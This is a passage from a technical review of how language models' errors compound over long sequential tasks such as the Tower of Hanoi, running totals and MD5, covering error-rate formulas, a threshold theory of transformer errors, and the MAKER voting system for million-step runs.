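$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1 - s_{n-1}) = (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c.$$

As $n$ grows, this upper bound approaches $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. If lucky recoveries are a tenth as common as errors, the final result of a very long chain is correct at most one time in 11. If $c$ is zero, the bound becomes $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ again. In the Apple study, a model could recover from a legal move in the wrong direction but not from an illegal one, so $p^n$ is slightly too low if $p$ counts both as errors.

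Dziri and colleagues allow only for recovery by luck, but a reasoning model can also go back over its working and fix a mistake before it writes the final list. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but leaves it to experiment to determine whether a trained model's errors are independent and whether the model can recover from them.

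### What the formula needs to assume

Independence matters less than the debate suggests. Let $p_i$ be the chance that step $i$ is right, given that every step before it was right. Then, with no assumption about independence at all,

$$\text{whole-run accuracy} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

If every factor equals $p$, the product is $p^n$. It therefore matters whether a model that has made no mistakes so far is as likely to get step 200 right as step 2.

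Errors after the first do not enter the product, because the run has already failed. Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes once its own mistakes are in its context, therefore cannot lower whole-run accuracy in a list where the first error is final. It can do harm in the model's working, where the model might otherwise have corrected an early mistake.

For a given average error rate, more runs are free of errors when the errors cluster than when they are independent. Mannem and colleagues therefore wrongly treat $p^n$ as an upper bound, on the grounds that an error which makes the next step harder can only reduce success. The example model makes an average of 1.76 errors per 255 moves. If its errors are independent, 17% of its eight-disk runs are error-free, but if they come in bursts of five, about 70% are. At the 5% error rate Mannem and colleagues use as an illustration,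 a model would still solve one five-disk puzzle in five, although they call the Tower of Hanoi "effectively unsolvable" from five disks upwards at any non-negligible error rate.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the idea that every token is equally risky. They cite research in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context, and propose separate error rates for these "key" tokens and for the rest:

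$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of key tokens. If $k$ grows more slowly than the text, and errors on the other tokens become very rare, accuracy on long answers falls far more slowly than $(1-e)^n$. These conditions may well hold for an essay, which has a limited number of facts and decisions to get right. In a Tower of Hanoi solution, the brackets and commas are easy, but the model must get a disk and a destination right in every move, so $k$ doubles with each added disk, as the number of moves does. For this puzzle, the two-rate formula therefore gives exponential decay again. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings, and have not fitted it to measured error rates.

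### Does one error rate fit the Apple results?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had near-perfect accuracy with five disks. The example model, with its one error in 145 moves, would solve 81% of five-disk puzzles and would get 25 out of 25 right only about once in 200 experiments. A lower error rate fits the five-disk result but predicts too many correct solutions on larger puzzles. If Claude solved 95% of five-disk puzzles, its error rate would be about one in 600 moves, and it should solve 66% of eight-disk puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found hardly any correct solutions at that size.

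The positions of the first errors also do not fit a single error rate. The Apple group found that the typical failure came at roughly move 45 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. A constant error rate that matched the eight-disk result would put the typical failure with ten disks at about move 47.

The occasional failures before move 50 with 12 disks are less of a problem, because with a constant error rate, the first error can come at very different points from run to run. The example model fails before move 50 in 29% of its runs, whatever the size of the puzzle, so these failures are not evidence of an inconsistent method.

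The near-perfect score at five disks is the clearest evidence that the error rate depends on the size of the puzzle. A model may have memorized the five-disk solution because it is short. It could also write the solution out several times and compare the copies, since each takes only about 310 tokens. On large puzzles, Claude sometimes skipped the working. Any of these would make $p$ higher for small puzzles than for large ones, so accuracy would fall more steeply than $p^n$ does with a constant $p$.

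*LEAD* tests single steps more directly by giving the same model, OpenAI's o4-mini, each position on the solution path separately, with the strategy in the prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate was at most 8% at any position, and errors were not concentrated in any group of positions. In most errors, the model chose the wrong move rather than recording the disks incorrectly.

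In Checker Jumping the errors were very uneven, which an average error rate would hide. Most steps had an error rate close to zero, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Five steps like that bring whole-run accuracy down to about 3%, even if the model gets every other step right. Usually o4-mini had miscounted. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, it left one out and produced a board that was too short. The fairly abrupt collapse on this puzzle is real, because accuracy drops once the board contains a row too long for the model to copy reliably.

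### Removing the random choices

Some critics blamed the collapse on sampling, the random choice of each token, because an unlucky choice becomes almost certain over thousands of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, on their own servers so they could be sure of the setting.

| Puzzle | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0 |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 18.2% at 8 disks, collapse at 9 | collapse at 8 |
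| Blocks World | 44.1% at 4 blocks, collapse at 30 | collapse at 4 |

They conclude that sampling does not cause the collapse and even delays it in these two puzzles. The first claim is sound, because a failed run at temperature zero must contain at least one wrong token to which the model gave the highest probability.

The second half is much weaker, because runs at temperature zero are not independent trials. Every attempt at a given size uses the same Tower of Hanoi prompt, and a model that always picks the most likely token will give the same answer each time, apart from occasional differences caused by hardware rounding. Twenty-five attempts therefore provide little more evidence than one, and they tend to all pass or all fail. If R1 has an 18% chance of writing a correct eight-disk solution, the one answer it gives at temperature zero may easily be wrong. The zero in the right-hand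 column therefore doesn't show that R1 is worse at temperature zero.

Reasoning models also tend to get stuck repeating themselves at temperature zero, where they always take the likeliest token. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, published in April 2026, notes that DeepSeek's documentation recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 for R1 for this reason. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) tested a very small model trained on R1's output on a set of mathematics problems. The model solved 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6 but only 61.7% at zero, because at zero it often looped or reached its length limit. Loops might explain why R1 did so badly on Blocks World at temperature zero, but Shojaee and colleagues do not separate looping answers from wrong moves. They ran R1 at temperatures of zero and 1.0, both outside DeepSeek's recommended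 range.

A better test at temperature zero would use many different puzzles of the same length, so that each run is a new trial. Sinha and colleagues did this with the task of keeping a running total of numbers. They gave each model 100 random versions, and accuracy fell with length at temperature zero much as it did at the usual settings. So even a model that makes no random choices has something like an error rate, because whether it makes a mistake depends on which inputs it happens to get.

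### A different formula: errors that build up to a threshold

Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind propose a cause for such errors in *A model of errors in transformers*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Raju and Netrapalli had found that a formula of the $p^n$ kind did not fit their data well, and they start from how a transformer works:

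1. To choose the next token, the model draws on the tokens before it and gives each one a weight. This mechanism is called attention. For simple procedures, only a few earlier tokens matter at each step. When adding two long numbers, for example, they are one digit from each number and the carry. A perfect model would give all the weight to these.
2. A real model gets the weights slightly wrong, so irrelevant tokens also contribute a little. As the run gets longer, there are more of them. If they are similar to one another, as the numbers in a list of moves are, their contributions can push in the same direction and add up.
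3. The result of the calculation is a vector, a long list of numbers, and the model writes the token whose own vector is closest to it. A small error does no harm, since the closest token is still the right one. The model writes a wrong token only when the error is larger than some threshold, $\tau$.
4. A run is therefore correct if the largest error at any point in it stays below $\tau$.

The third step explains how models can be perfect on short tasks despite constant small inaccuracies. Each time the model writes the right token, it discards the small error and starts the next step from an exact symbol. The third step also explains why temperature has no role in the theory. The theory concerns the vector, which is the same at any temperature.

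To get a formula, Raju and Netrapalli assume that the largest error can point in $q$ independent directions, one for each kind of wrong token that could plausibly compete with the right one. Its size in each direction follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 c^{2\alpha}$, where $c$ is the length of the task. If the contributions from irrelevant tokens all push the same way, $\alpha = 1$. If they are independent and partly cancel, $\alpha = \tfrac12$. The run succeeds if the squares of the $q$ errors add up to less than $\tau^2$, and the probability of that is

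$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2\,r\,c^{2\alpha}}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}, \qquad r = \frac{q\,\sigma^2}{\tau^2}, \qquad \gamma(s,x) = \int_0^x t^{\,s-1}e^{-t}\,dt.$$

$\Gamma(s)$ is the same integral taken to infinity, so $a$ is the share of the total area under a curve that lies to the left of $x$. As the task gets longer, $x$ shrinks and so does the share. With $q = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the integral is easy and the formula reduces to

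$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

Raju and Netrapalli set $\alpha$ to 1 and fit a noise rate, $r$, and a number of error directions, $q$, for each model and task. The average squared error is $rc^2$ times the squared threshold, so the two are equal when $c = 1/\sqrt{r}$.

For long tasks the formula predicts a slower decline than $p^n$ does. When $x$ is small, $e^{-t}$ is close to 1 over the whole range of the integral, so

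$$\gamma(s,x) \approx \int_0^x t^{\,s-1}\,dt = \frac{x^s}{s}.$$

Substituting $s = q/2$ and $x = q/(2rc^{2\alpha})$ shows that accuracy is proportional to $(c^{-2\alpha})^{q/2}$, which is $c^{-\alpha q}$. The study's main text gives the exponent as $-2\alpha q$, but this looks like a slip because the expansion in its appendix matches this derivation. With $\alpha = 1$ and $q = 3$, doubling the length of an already long task divides accuracy by eight. Under $p^n$, doubling the length squares the accuracy, so a model at 1% drops to 0.01%.

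### The formula and the Tower of Hanoi

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi they used their ten-disk variant with shuffled labels, and $c$ was the number of opening moves that the prompt asked for. Besides the binary rule for choosing the disk, the prompt gave the direction in which each disk travels, so the models had no method to find. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, usually with 200 attempts at each length. All three were reasoning models from 2025. The last column below follows from the fitted values of $r$ and $q$:

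| Model | $r$ | $q$ | Moves at which accuracy is 50% |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00088 | 3.4 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00026 | 3.2 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.000075 | 3.0 | 130 |

The formula fitted all three. The values of $q$ are also close together, as one would expect if $q$ depends mainly on the task and $r$ on the model.

The next table compares the fitted curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the curve for a constant error rate that has the same 50% point. The values are calculated, not measured. The number of disks is the puzzle size that would require that many moves.

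| Moves | Disks | Constant error rate | Threshold formula |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 31 | 5 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 63 | 6 | 71% | 98% |
| 127 | 7 | 51% | 52% |
| 255 | 8 | 26% | 11% |
| 511 | 9 | 7% | 1.5% |
| 1,023 | 10 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The threshold formula gives hardly any failures at five disks and very few successes at eight or nine, a pattern that a constant error rate could not produce. In the theory, the method stays the same for small and large puzzles, but the noise grows with length until it is often larger than the threshold. Someone who saw only the last column might think instead that the model had lost the ability to reason somewhere around seven disks.

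These numbers may not apply directly to the Apple study. On its fitted curve, R1 would get 255 moves right about 0.2% of the time, but it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles in the Apple study. The relabelled disks probably explain much of the gap, because they add a look-up to every move and remove any help R1 got from having seen the standard solution in training.

### Where the formula fails

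The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added two ordinary numbers. The model's accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it used different methods for different lengths, in which case no single pair of values for $r$ and $q$ could describe its accuracy.

They checked this with a new prompt that told the model to split each number into digits, reverse the two lists, pair up the digits, add each pair and then deal with the carries, writing out the result of every stage. The prompt avoided the word "addition" so that it wouldn't trigger any habits the model had learned. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the curve, as did the other two models. This supports their explanation of the failure. It also makes the good fit on the Tower of Hanoi more informative, since a model that switched methods or gave up at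 some length should have strayed from the curve there too.

### Does a good fit prove the cause?

A curve that starts near 100%, falls and levels off towards zero is common, and processes other than noise in a model's attention could produce it. For example, accuracy would fall in much the same way if a model checked its work well on short tasks but less and less on longer ones.

The fit cannot settle the details of the theory. Raju and Netrapalli found that $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and $\alpha = 1$, which represent different accounts of how the errors combine, fit about equally well across all their tasks and models, and that the best single value is 0.74. They prefer 1 because it makes $q$ easier to interpret as a count of plausible wrong tokens. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition with the prescribed method, where the formula fits, $q$ is 0.56, and a count below one is hard to interpret. They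 chose the normal distribution for simplicity.

Besides fitting curves, Raju and Netrapalli tested their theory by changing the prompt. If models fail because they attend to the wrong tokens, labelling each token should help. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, so that the digit in the hundreds place, for example, carries the label $x^2$. Flash's noise rate on multiplication fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. This improvement supports the theory, but the new prompt also split the work into smaller written stages and included an instruction to check the conversions carefully, and either change could have helped by itself.

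None of these experiments measured attention inside a model. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so researchers could record how much attention it gives to irrelevant tokens during a long run and check whether that amount rises before the first wrong move.

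## How many steps can models execute when they are given the plan?

In the Tower of Hanoi, a model has to choose each move and keep track of the disks. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no such choices. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the user supplies one or more of the words, and the model has to look up their numbers, add them to a running total and reply with the new total. The words the user supplies are the plan, and the dictionary contains everything else the model needs to know.

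Here are three turns, using entries from the dictionary they print:

| Turn | Word | Number | Correct total | Total after a slip on turn 2 |
|---:|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 |

In the last column, the model gets turn 2 wrong and then correctly subtracts 64 from that wrong total. The run has failed, but turn 3 still counts as a correct step because Sinha and colleagues compare each total with the one before it. A model can therefore have high step accuracy in a run where almost every total is wrong.

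### The first 15 turns

Sinha and colleagues began with the easiest version, one word per turn, and told the models to reply with the total and no working. They tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and ran each model 100 times. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% whole-run accuracy within 15 turns. A test of the first turn alone would have missed this decline. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would give the same result.

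Within each family, larger models stayed accurate for more steps. Greater knowledge cannot explain this, because the dictionary is in the prompt, though it is part of why larger models usually do better on tests.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. The models could look up words, or add pairs of numbers, over long runs with almost no mistakes. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in managing the total and the look-ups together. Some of it may also come from not being allowed to write out intermediate steps, because the models had to finish both the look-up and the addition before writing the answer. When given two words per turn under the same restriction, every model in the two families failed.

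### Mistakes in the history

Step accuracy fell as the conversation went on, and Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. The longer conversation might make the right numbers harder to find, or the models might be self-conditioning, meaning that their own earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Ordinary runs cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the conversation gets longer and mistakes accumulate at the same time.

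The researchers separated the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of earlier mistakes by replacing the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these were wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier reply is correct, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from length. Any further drop when more of the replies are wrong must come from the mistakes, because the length is the same.

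Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a perfect history, and it fell further as the researchers planted more errors in that history. The largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, so they tend to follow a list of wrong sums with another wrong sum.

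Self-conditioning explains why a model that has made one mistake may keep making them, which matters when mistakes can be fixed. It begins only after the first mistake, so it can't explain why Qwen3-32B's whole-run accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns.

A single mistake in a model's history may do less damage than many. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a 400-step task in which each reply had to begin with a count of the records processed so far. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count in one of its replies by 10. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model kept adding 1 correctly without fixing the mistake, so every later step was right by Sinha's measure. When each new message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned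 to the correct count within two steps.

The model also lost count in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. This result comes from one small, compressed model, but it suggests that not every decline over a long conversation is due to the model's own mistakes.

Getting one step right may make a model more likely to get later steps right. *LEAD* asked for eight moves at a time in Checker Jumping, and found that when GPT-5.2 got the first move right, it usually got the other seven right too. The pattern was weaker in o4-mini. But the experiment only sorted the models' own answers by whether the first move was correct, and did not insert correct or incorrect moves to test their effect. A model that has read the board properly is likely to get both the first move and the later ones right, so the first move need not be the cause.

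Step accuracy does not necessarily decline over a long calculation. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that when some models added long numbers, their errors at a certain kind of carry were consistent with a constant, independent chance of error at each such carry.

### What thinking changes

Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error experiment on the Qwen3 models with thinking enabled. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many of the earlier replies were wrong, even when all of them were. They suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer more than the most likely continuation. The software also deleted the thinking from earlier turns, so the models started fresh on each turn. In the thinking the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their previous answers.

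Simpler measures worked less well. Gemma3 models that were prompted to write out their steps, without special training, still did worse after a history of mistakes. Asking models to check the previous total before adding to it helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks used up the context window, and accuracy later fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from this instruction, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

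Thinking removed the influence of wrong answers from earlier turns, but within a single response a model still reads its own working. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where that working gets stuck in a loop. They wrote 700 problems of kinds that tend to cause loops, including 100 Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Qwen3-8B got stuck repeating the same statements in 10.4% of its attempts, compared with 1.7% for the base version, which has had no reasoning training. For Qwen3-14B the figures were 5.4% and 0.2%. The loops often began after a run of sentences starting with words such as "But" and "Wait", when the model could not find a solution and kept trying.

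The strongest models in that study rarely repeated themselves. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each repeated statements in 0.3% of attempts and strings of digits in 4% to 5%. These rates cover all seven kinds of problem, so they do not show how often loops spoil a Tower of Hanoi solution.

### Thousands of steps in one response

Sinha and colleagues next gave models all the words at once and asked only for the final total. They used a binary search to look for the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80% of the time, trying more words if the model passed and fewer if it failed.

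Without any working, even very large models could not manage more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, handled more than 100. The best reasoning models went much further. The last column below gives the constant error rate that would produce each result:

| Model | Words at 80% accuracy | Equivalent to one error in |
|:---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 9,750 steps |
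| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1,940 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,720 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 540 steps |

To save money, the researchers used only 20 to 50 runs per test for such models. In 20 runs, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will often score 70% or 90%, and one unlucky score can send the search in the wrong direction. The small gap between Claude and Grok is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but GPT-5's lead is far too large to be luck.

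These step counts can't be converted into Tower of Hanoi moves. A model that adds 2,176 numbers can correct mistakes in its working, because the test checks only the final total. In a Tower of Hanoi answer of the same length, a mistake in any of more than 2,000 moves can make the answer wrong. The sum also takes less writing. Sinha and colleagues allowed thinking models 32,000 tokens, which is fewer than 15 for each of the 2,176 numbers.

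### Steps that have to follow one another

Sinha and colleagues point out another limit of this test, which is that the numbers do not have to be added in order. You can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total of 2,176 numbers in 12 rounds. In theory, a transformer could do this inside its layers without writing out any steps, so a future model might pass the test without getting better at long sequences. The objection does not apply to the version with one word per turn, because the words arrive one at a time. It does not apply to the Tower of Hanoi either, as long as the solver works out each move from the current position of the disks, because the position after move 500 depends on the position after move 499.

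As a partial remedy, they replaced the numbers with 2 × 2 grids of numbers, called matrices, which the model had to multiply together. Two entries from their dictionary give

$$\begin{pmatrix} -3 & 9 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 \\ 5 & -5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 27 & -54 \\ -9 & 18 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left entry, for example, is $-3 \times 6 + 9 \times 5 = 27$. The order matters, because swapping the two matrices gives a different result. The results were similar to those for sums. No model could multiply even two matrices without writing out its working, and thinking helped a great deal. But this task can be split up too. To multiply four matrices, you can multiply the first two and the last two separately, then multiply the two products.

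MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints, is much harder to split. It turns a text into a code of 32 characters by mixing four large numbers in 64 rounds, and its designer built it so that nobody can predict the result without going through the rounds. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, carry out the procedure. In their basic version, small programs did the arithmetic. The model had to make 196 calls to these programs in the right order and pass the correct numbers from each call to the next.

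On one provider's servers, the model produced the right code in 21 runs, a wrong code in 13, and no code in 71. Pai and Xian report a success rate of 62%, which excludes the 71 runs that produced no code. Including them would lower the rate to 20%, though some were development runs that the researchers had stopped themselves. Even at the lower rate, a fairly small model can sometimes get through nearly 200 strictly dependent steps without a mistake.

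The model succeeded only when its earlier thinking stayed in the context. When Pai and Xian deleted the thinking, or moved the same words into the visible replies, the model usually failed within the first 24 calls. The Qwen3 models in the running-total experiment did well without their earlier thinking, so whether to keep it seems to depend on the model and the task.

The most common mistake in the MD5 runs came at the end of a round, when the four numbers have to change places. In seven long runs, the model also skipped from round 39 to round 48. The running-total task cannot reveal such mistakes because the user always supplies the next word, so the model cannot lose its place in the plan.

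*An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) tested newer models on another step-by-step task, simulating Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. The researchers generated 116 machines at random, so no model could have memorised the runs. On each turn the model had to apply one rule, explain its work in seven stages, and write out the new tape. A run ended at the first mistake.

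Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its accuracy was below 25% from 60 steps onwards. It beat three newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so newer models do not always sustain longer runs. Lima and colleagues note that results also varied with the mode a model ran in. Each step takes more work than moving a disk, because the model has to find the right rule and copy the whole tape, so 60 steps are not equivalent to 60 moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

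### Later results on the Tower of Hanoi

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of computer-generated problem, including the Tower of Hanoi. It varies the starting position and the names of the pegs, which makes a memorised list of moves less useful, and it sets the number of disks to suit each model's output limit. At about 12 tokens a move, eight disks take 3,060 tokens, and the paper treats eight disks as the safe maximum for a model limited to 32,000 tokens. It suggests ten disks for a limit of 128,000.

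This avoids the dispute about output limits, but the benchmark cannot show where a model that solves eight disks reliably would start to fail. Srivastava and colleagues also report that, without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.8% for GPT-5 and by 44.0% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest version. These are averages over many kinds of problem, so they do not show how many moves either model could make.

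Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, give accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi for each number of disks. They also had other language models read the working and flag any statement that the answer would be too long to write out. The last column gives the share of each model's failures that they put down to such doubts and not to a mistaken attempt:

| Model | 6 disks | 7 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks | Failures put down to doubts about length |
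|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 95% | 83% | 61% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 82% | 55% | 16% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 74% | 41% | 8% | 73% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 88% | 66% | 34% | 7% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 60% | 29% | 5% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 52% | 22% | 3% | 5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 41% of the eight-disk puzzles here but hardly any in the Apple study. This prompt, unlike Apple's, did not require complete lists of moves in the working, which may account for some of the difference. The same model can therefore collapse at different puzzle sizes in different studies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than 3.7, but by less than one disk.

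Accuracy at first drops faster than a constant error rate would cause, and later more slowly, as the threshold formula predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96% with six disks. At the error rate implied by that score, it would have scored 85% with eight disks, but it scored 55%. At the error rate implied by 55%, it would have scored 9% with ten disks, but it scored 16%.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Igbinedion and colleagues say they used 30 puzzles of each size, but some of their scores, such as 98% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with five disks, are impossible with 30. The 12-disk results have a bigger problem. The researchers estimate that Claude models use about 25 tokens a move in this format, or roughly 102,000 tokens for 12 disks, but they limited those models to 64,000. A Claude model that called the 12-disk answer too long was therefore correct, though the researchers treat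 all their puzzles as fitting within the limits.

The flagging was also unreliable. People who read a sample of the same working disagreed with about a fifth of the flags in each direction. Still, the difference between 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is large. The newer model mostly failed while trying to solve the puzzle, so avoiding long answers cannot be the main reason it failed.

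Igbinedion and colleagues also tested whether reducing this reluctance through training would make a model more accurate. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on correct working that contained no complaints about length, using puzzles with an even number of disks, and then tested it on puzzles with an odd number. With seven disks, the rate of such complaints fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but the model solved only two puzzles out of 30, up from one. For this model at least, giving up was not the main reason it failed.

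### The newest models

Nobody seems to have published how many Tower of Hanoi moves, or steps in the running-total task, models of the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 generations can execute. The thresholds above describe older models, mostly from 2025, so they don't establish limits for current ones.

Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, tested four more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks where each step uses the results of earlier ones, and deliberately withheld some of those results. In one 64-step run of additions, 19 errors came at steps where a result was missing, and the other 26 came from correct additions to results that were already wrong. In a separate recall task, supplying the missing result raised accuracy on the affected steps to 100%, while an irrelevant value of the same length left it at zero. The models could perform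 the operations, but because the experimenters removed the results themselves, these tests do not show how often a model loses a result that is still in its context.

*GlobeBench* (2026) comes closer to that question and tests GPT-6 Astra. Models must simulate a software environment and report the outcome of each action. In one of the long tests, the first action defines formulas for a resource's status and for the weight of each sponsor's vote. The model must keep a value used in these formulas up to date for about 720 turns, then apply the formulas to decide which requests to allow.

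Astra led the benchmark but failed 20 of the 76 long tests of this kind. In the example that *GlobeBench* analyses, the model calculated correctly from a value it had recorded wrongly. Other current models also lost marks because the checker could not read some of their answers. When answers had to be in a standard data format, it could read only 80% of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 73% of those from GPT-6 Sol.

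Measuring Astra's horizon length would require running it on the same task at many lengths to find where its accuracy falls to 50% or 80%. The failure rate of 20 in 76 covers only one length. Sinha and colleagues released the code for their running-total task, which can generate new tests of any length.

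## Can a run of a million steps be made free of errors?

A 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would make about 1,050 errors, and its chance of making none is effectively zero. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin completed this puzzle without a wrong move. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model with no reasoning training. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes their system, MAKER, which queries the model several times about each move and chooses among the answers by vote.

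### One call per move

MAKER starts a fresh model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a solved three-disk example, a strategy, the current disk positions and the previous move. The strategy is the usual one of alternating between moving disk 1 and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model can work out which of the two comes next from the previous move.

The model replies with its move and the resulting position. An ordinary program copies both into the next prompt, so the model works out each new position but does not have to remember it. Since each call starts with a clean context, a mistake in one answer can't set off the self-conditioning that leads models to repeat their errors. Short calls should also help if *A model of errors in transformers* is right that noise builds up with the length of a run.

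If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, a run split into a million separate calls is as sure to include a mistake as one long answer. Splitting helps because each call covers a small question with a definite answer, and the program can repeat the call.

### How the vote works

The program keeps sampling answers until one leads every other by $k$ votes. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

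Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins after $w$ wrong votes. It must have received $w+k$ votes, so the sequence has probability $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now turn every right vote in it into a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer wins instead, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The second probability is always $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$ times the first, whatever $w$ is. That ratio must therefore also hold between the total chances of a wrong and a right decision, which gives

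$$P(\text{right decision}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

The chance that a run of $s$ steps has no errors is the chance that the vote is right at one step, raised to the power $s$. With a 1% error rate, $\frac{1-p}{p}$ is 1/99. At $k=3$ the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, so a 20-disk run would contain 1.08 wrong decisions on average, and the chance that it contains none is $e^{-1.08}$, or 34%. At $k=4$ the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99%.

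| Error rate of a single answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

In theory, even a model that gets one step in ten wrong would have a 98% chance of completing a million steps without an error at $k=8$.

Each extra vote of lead makes wrong decisions 99 times rarer when the error rate is 1%, so the run can be 99 times as long for the same risk. The lead needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a chance $t$ of a perfect run, it is about

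$$k \approx \frac{\ln\left(s/\ln\frac{1}{t}\right)}{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

rounded up. With one error in 1,000 and a target of 95%, 20 disks need a lead of three. The 64 disks of the legend take about 18 trillion times as many moves, but need a lead of only seven. They would still need some 130 billion billion calls, because every move requires at least seven.

### Why not ask for more moves at a time?

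The program could ask for $m$ moves per call and vote on the whole list. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{s\,k}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}.$$

The factor $p^{m-1}$ makes the cost grow exponentially with $m$. A list of 1,000 moves at a 1% error rate is entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts, and the wrong lists nearly all differ from one another. The program would have to pay for a great many useless answers before any list pulled ahead. At the same $k$, the formula gives these costs:

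| Moves per call | Cost relative to one move per call |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 |

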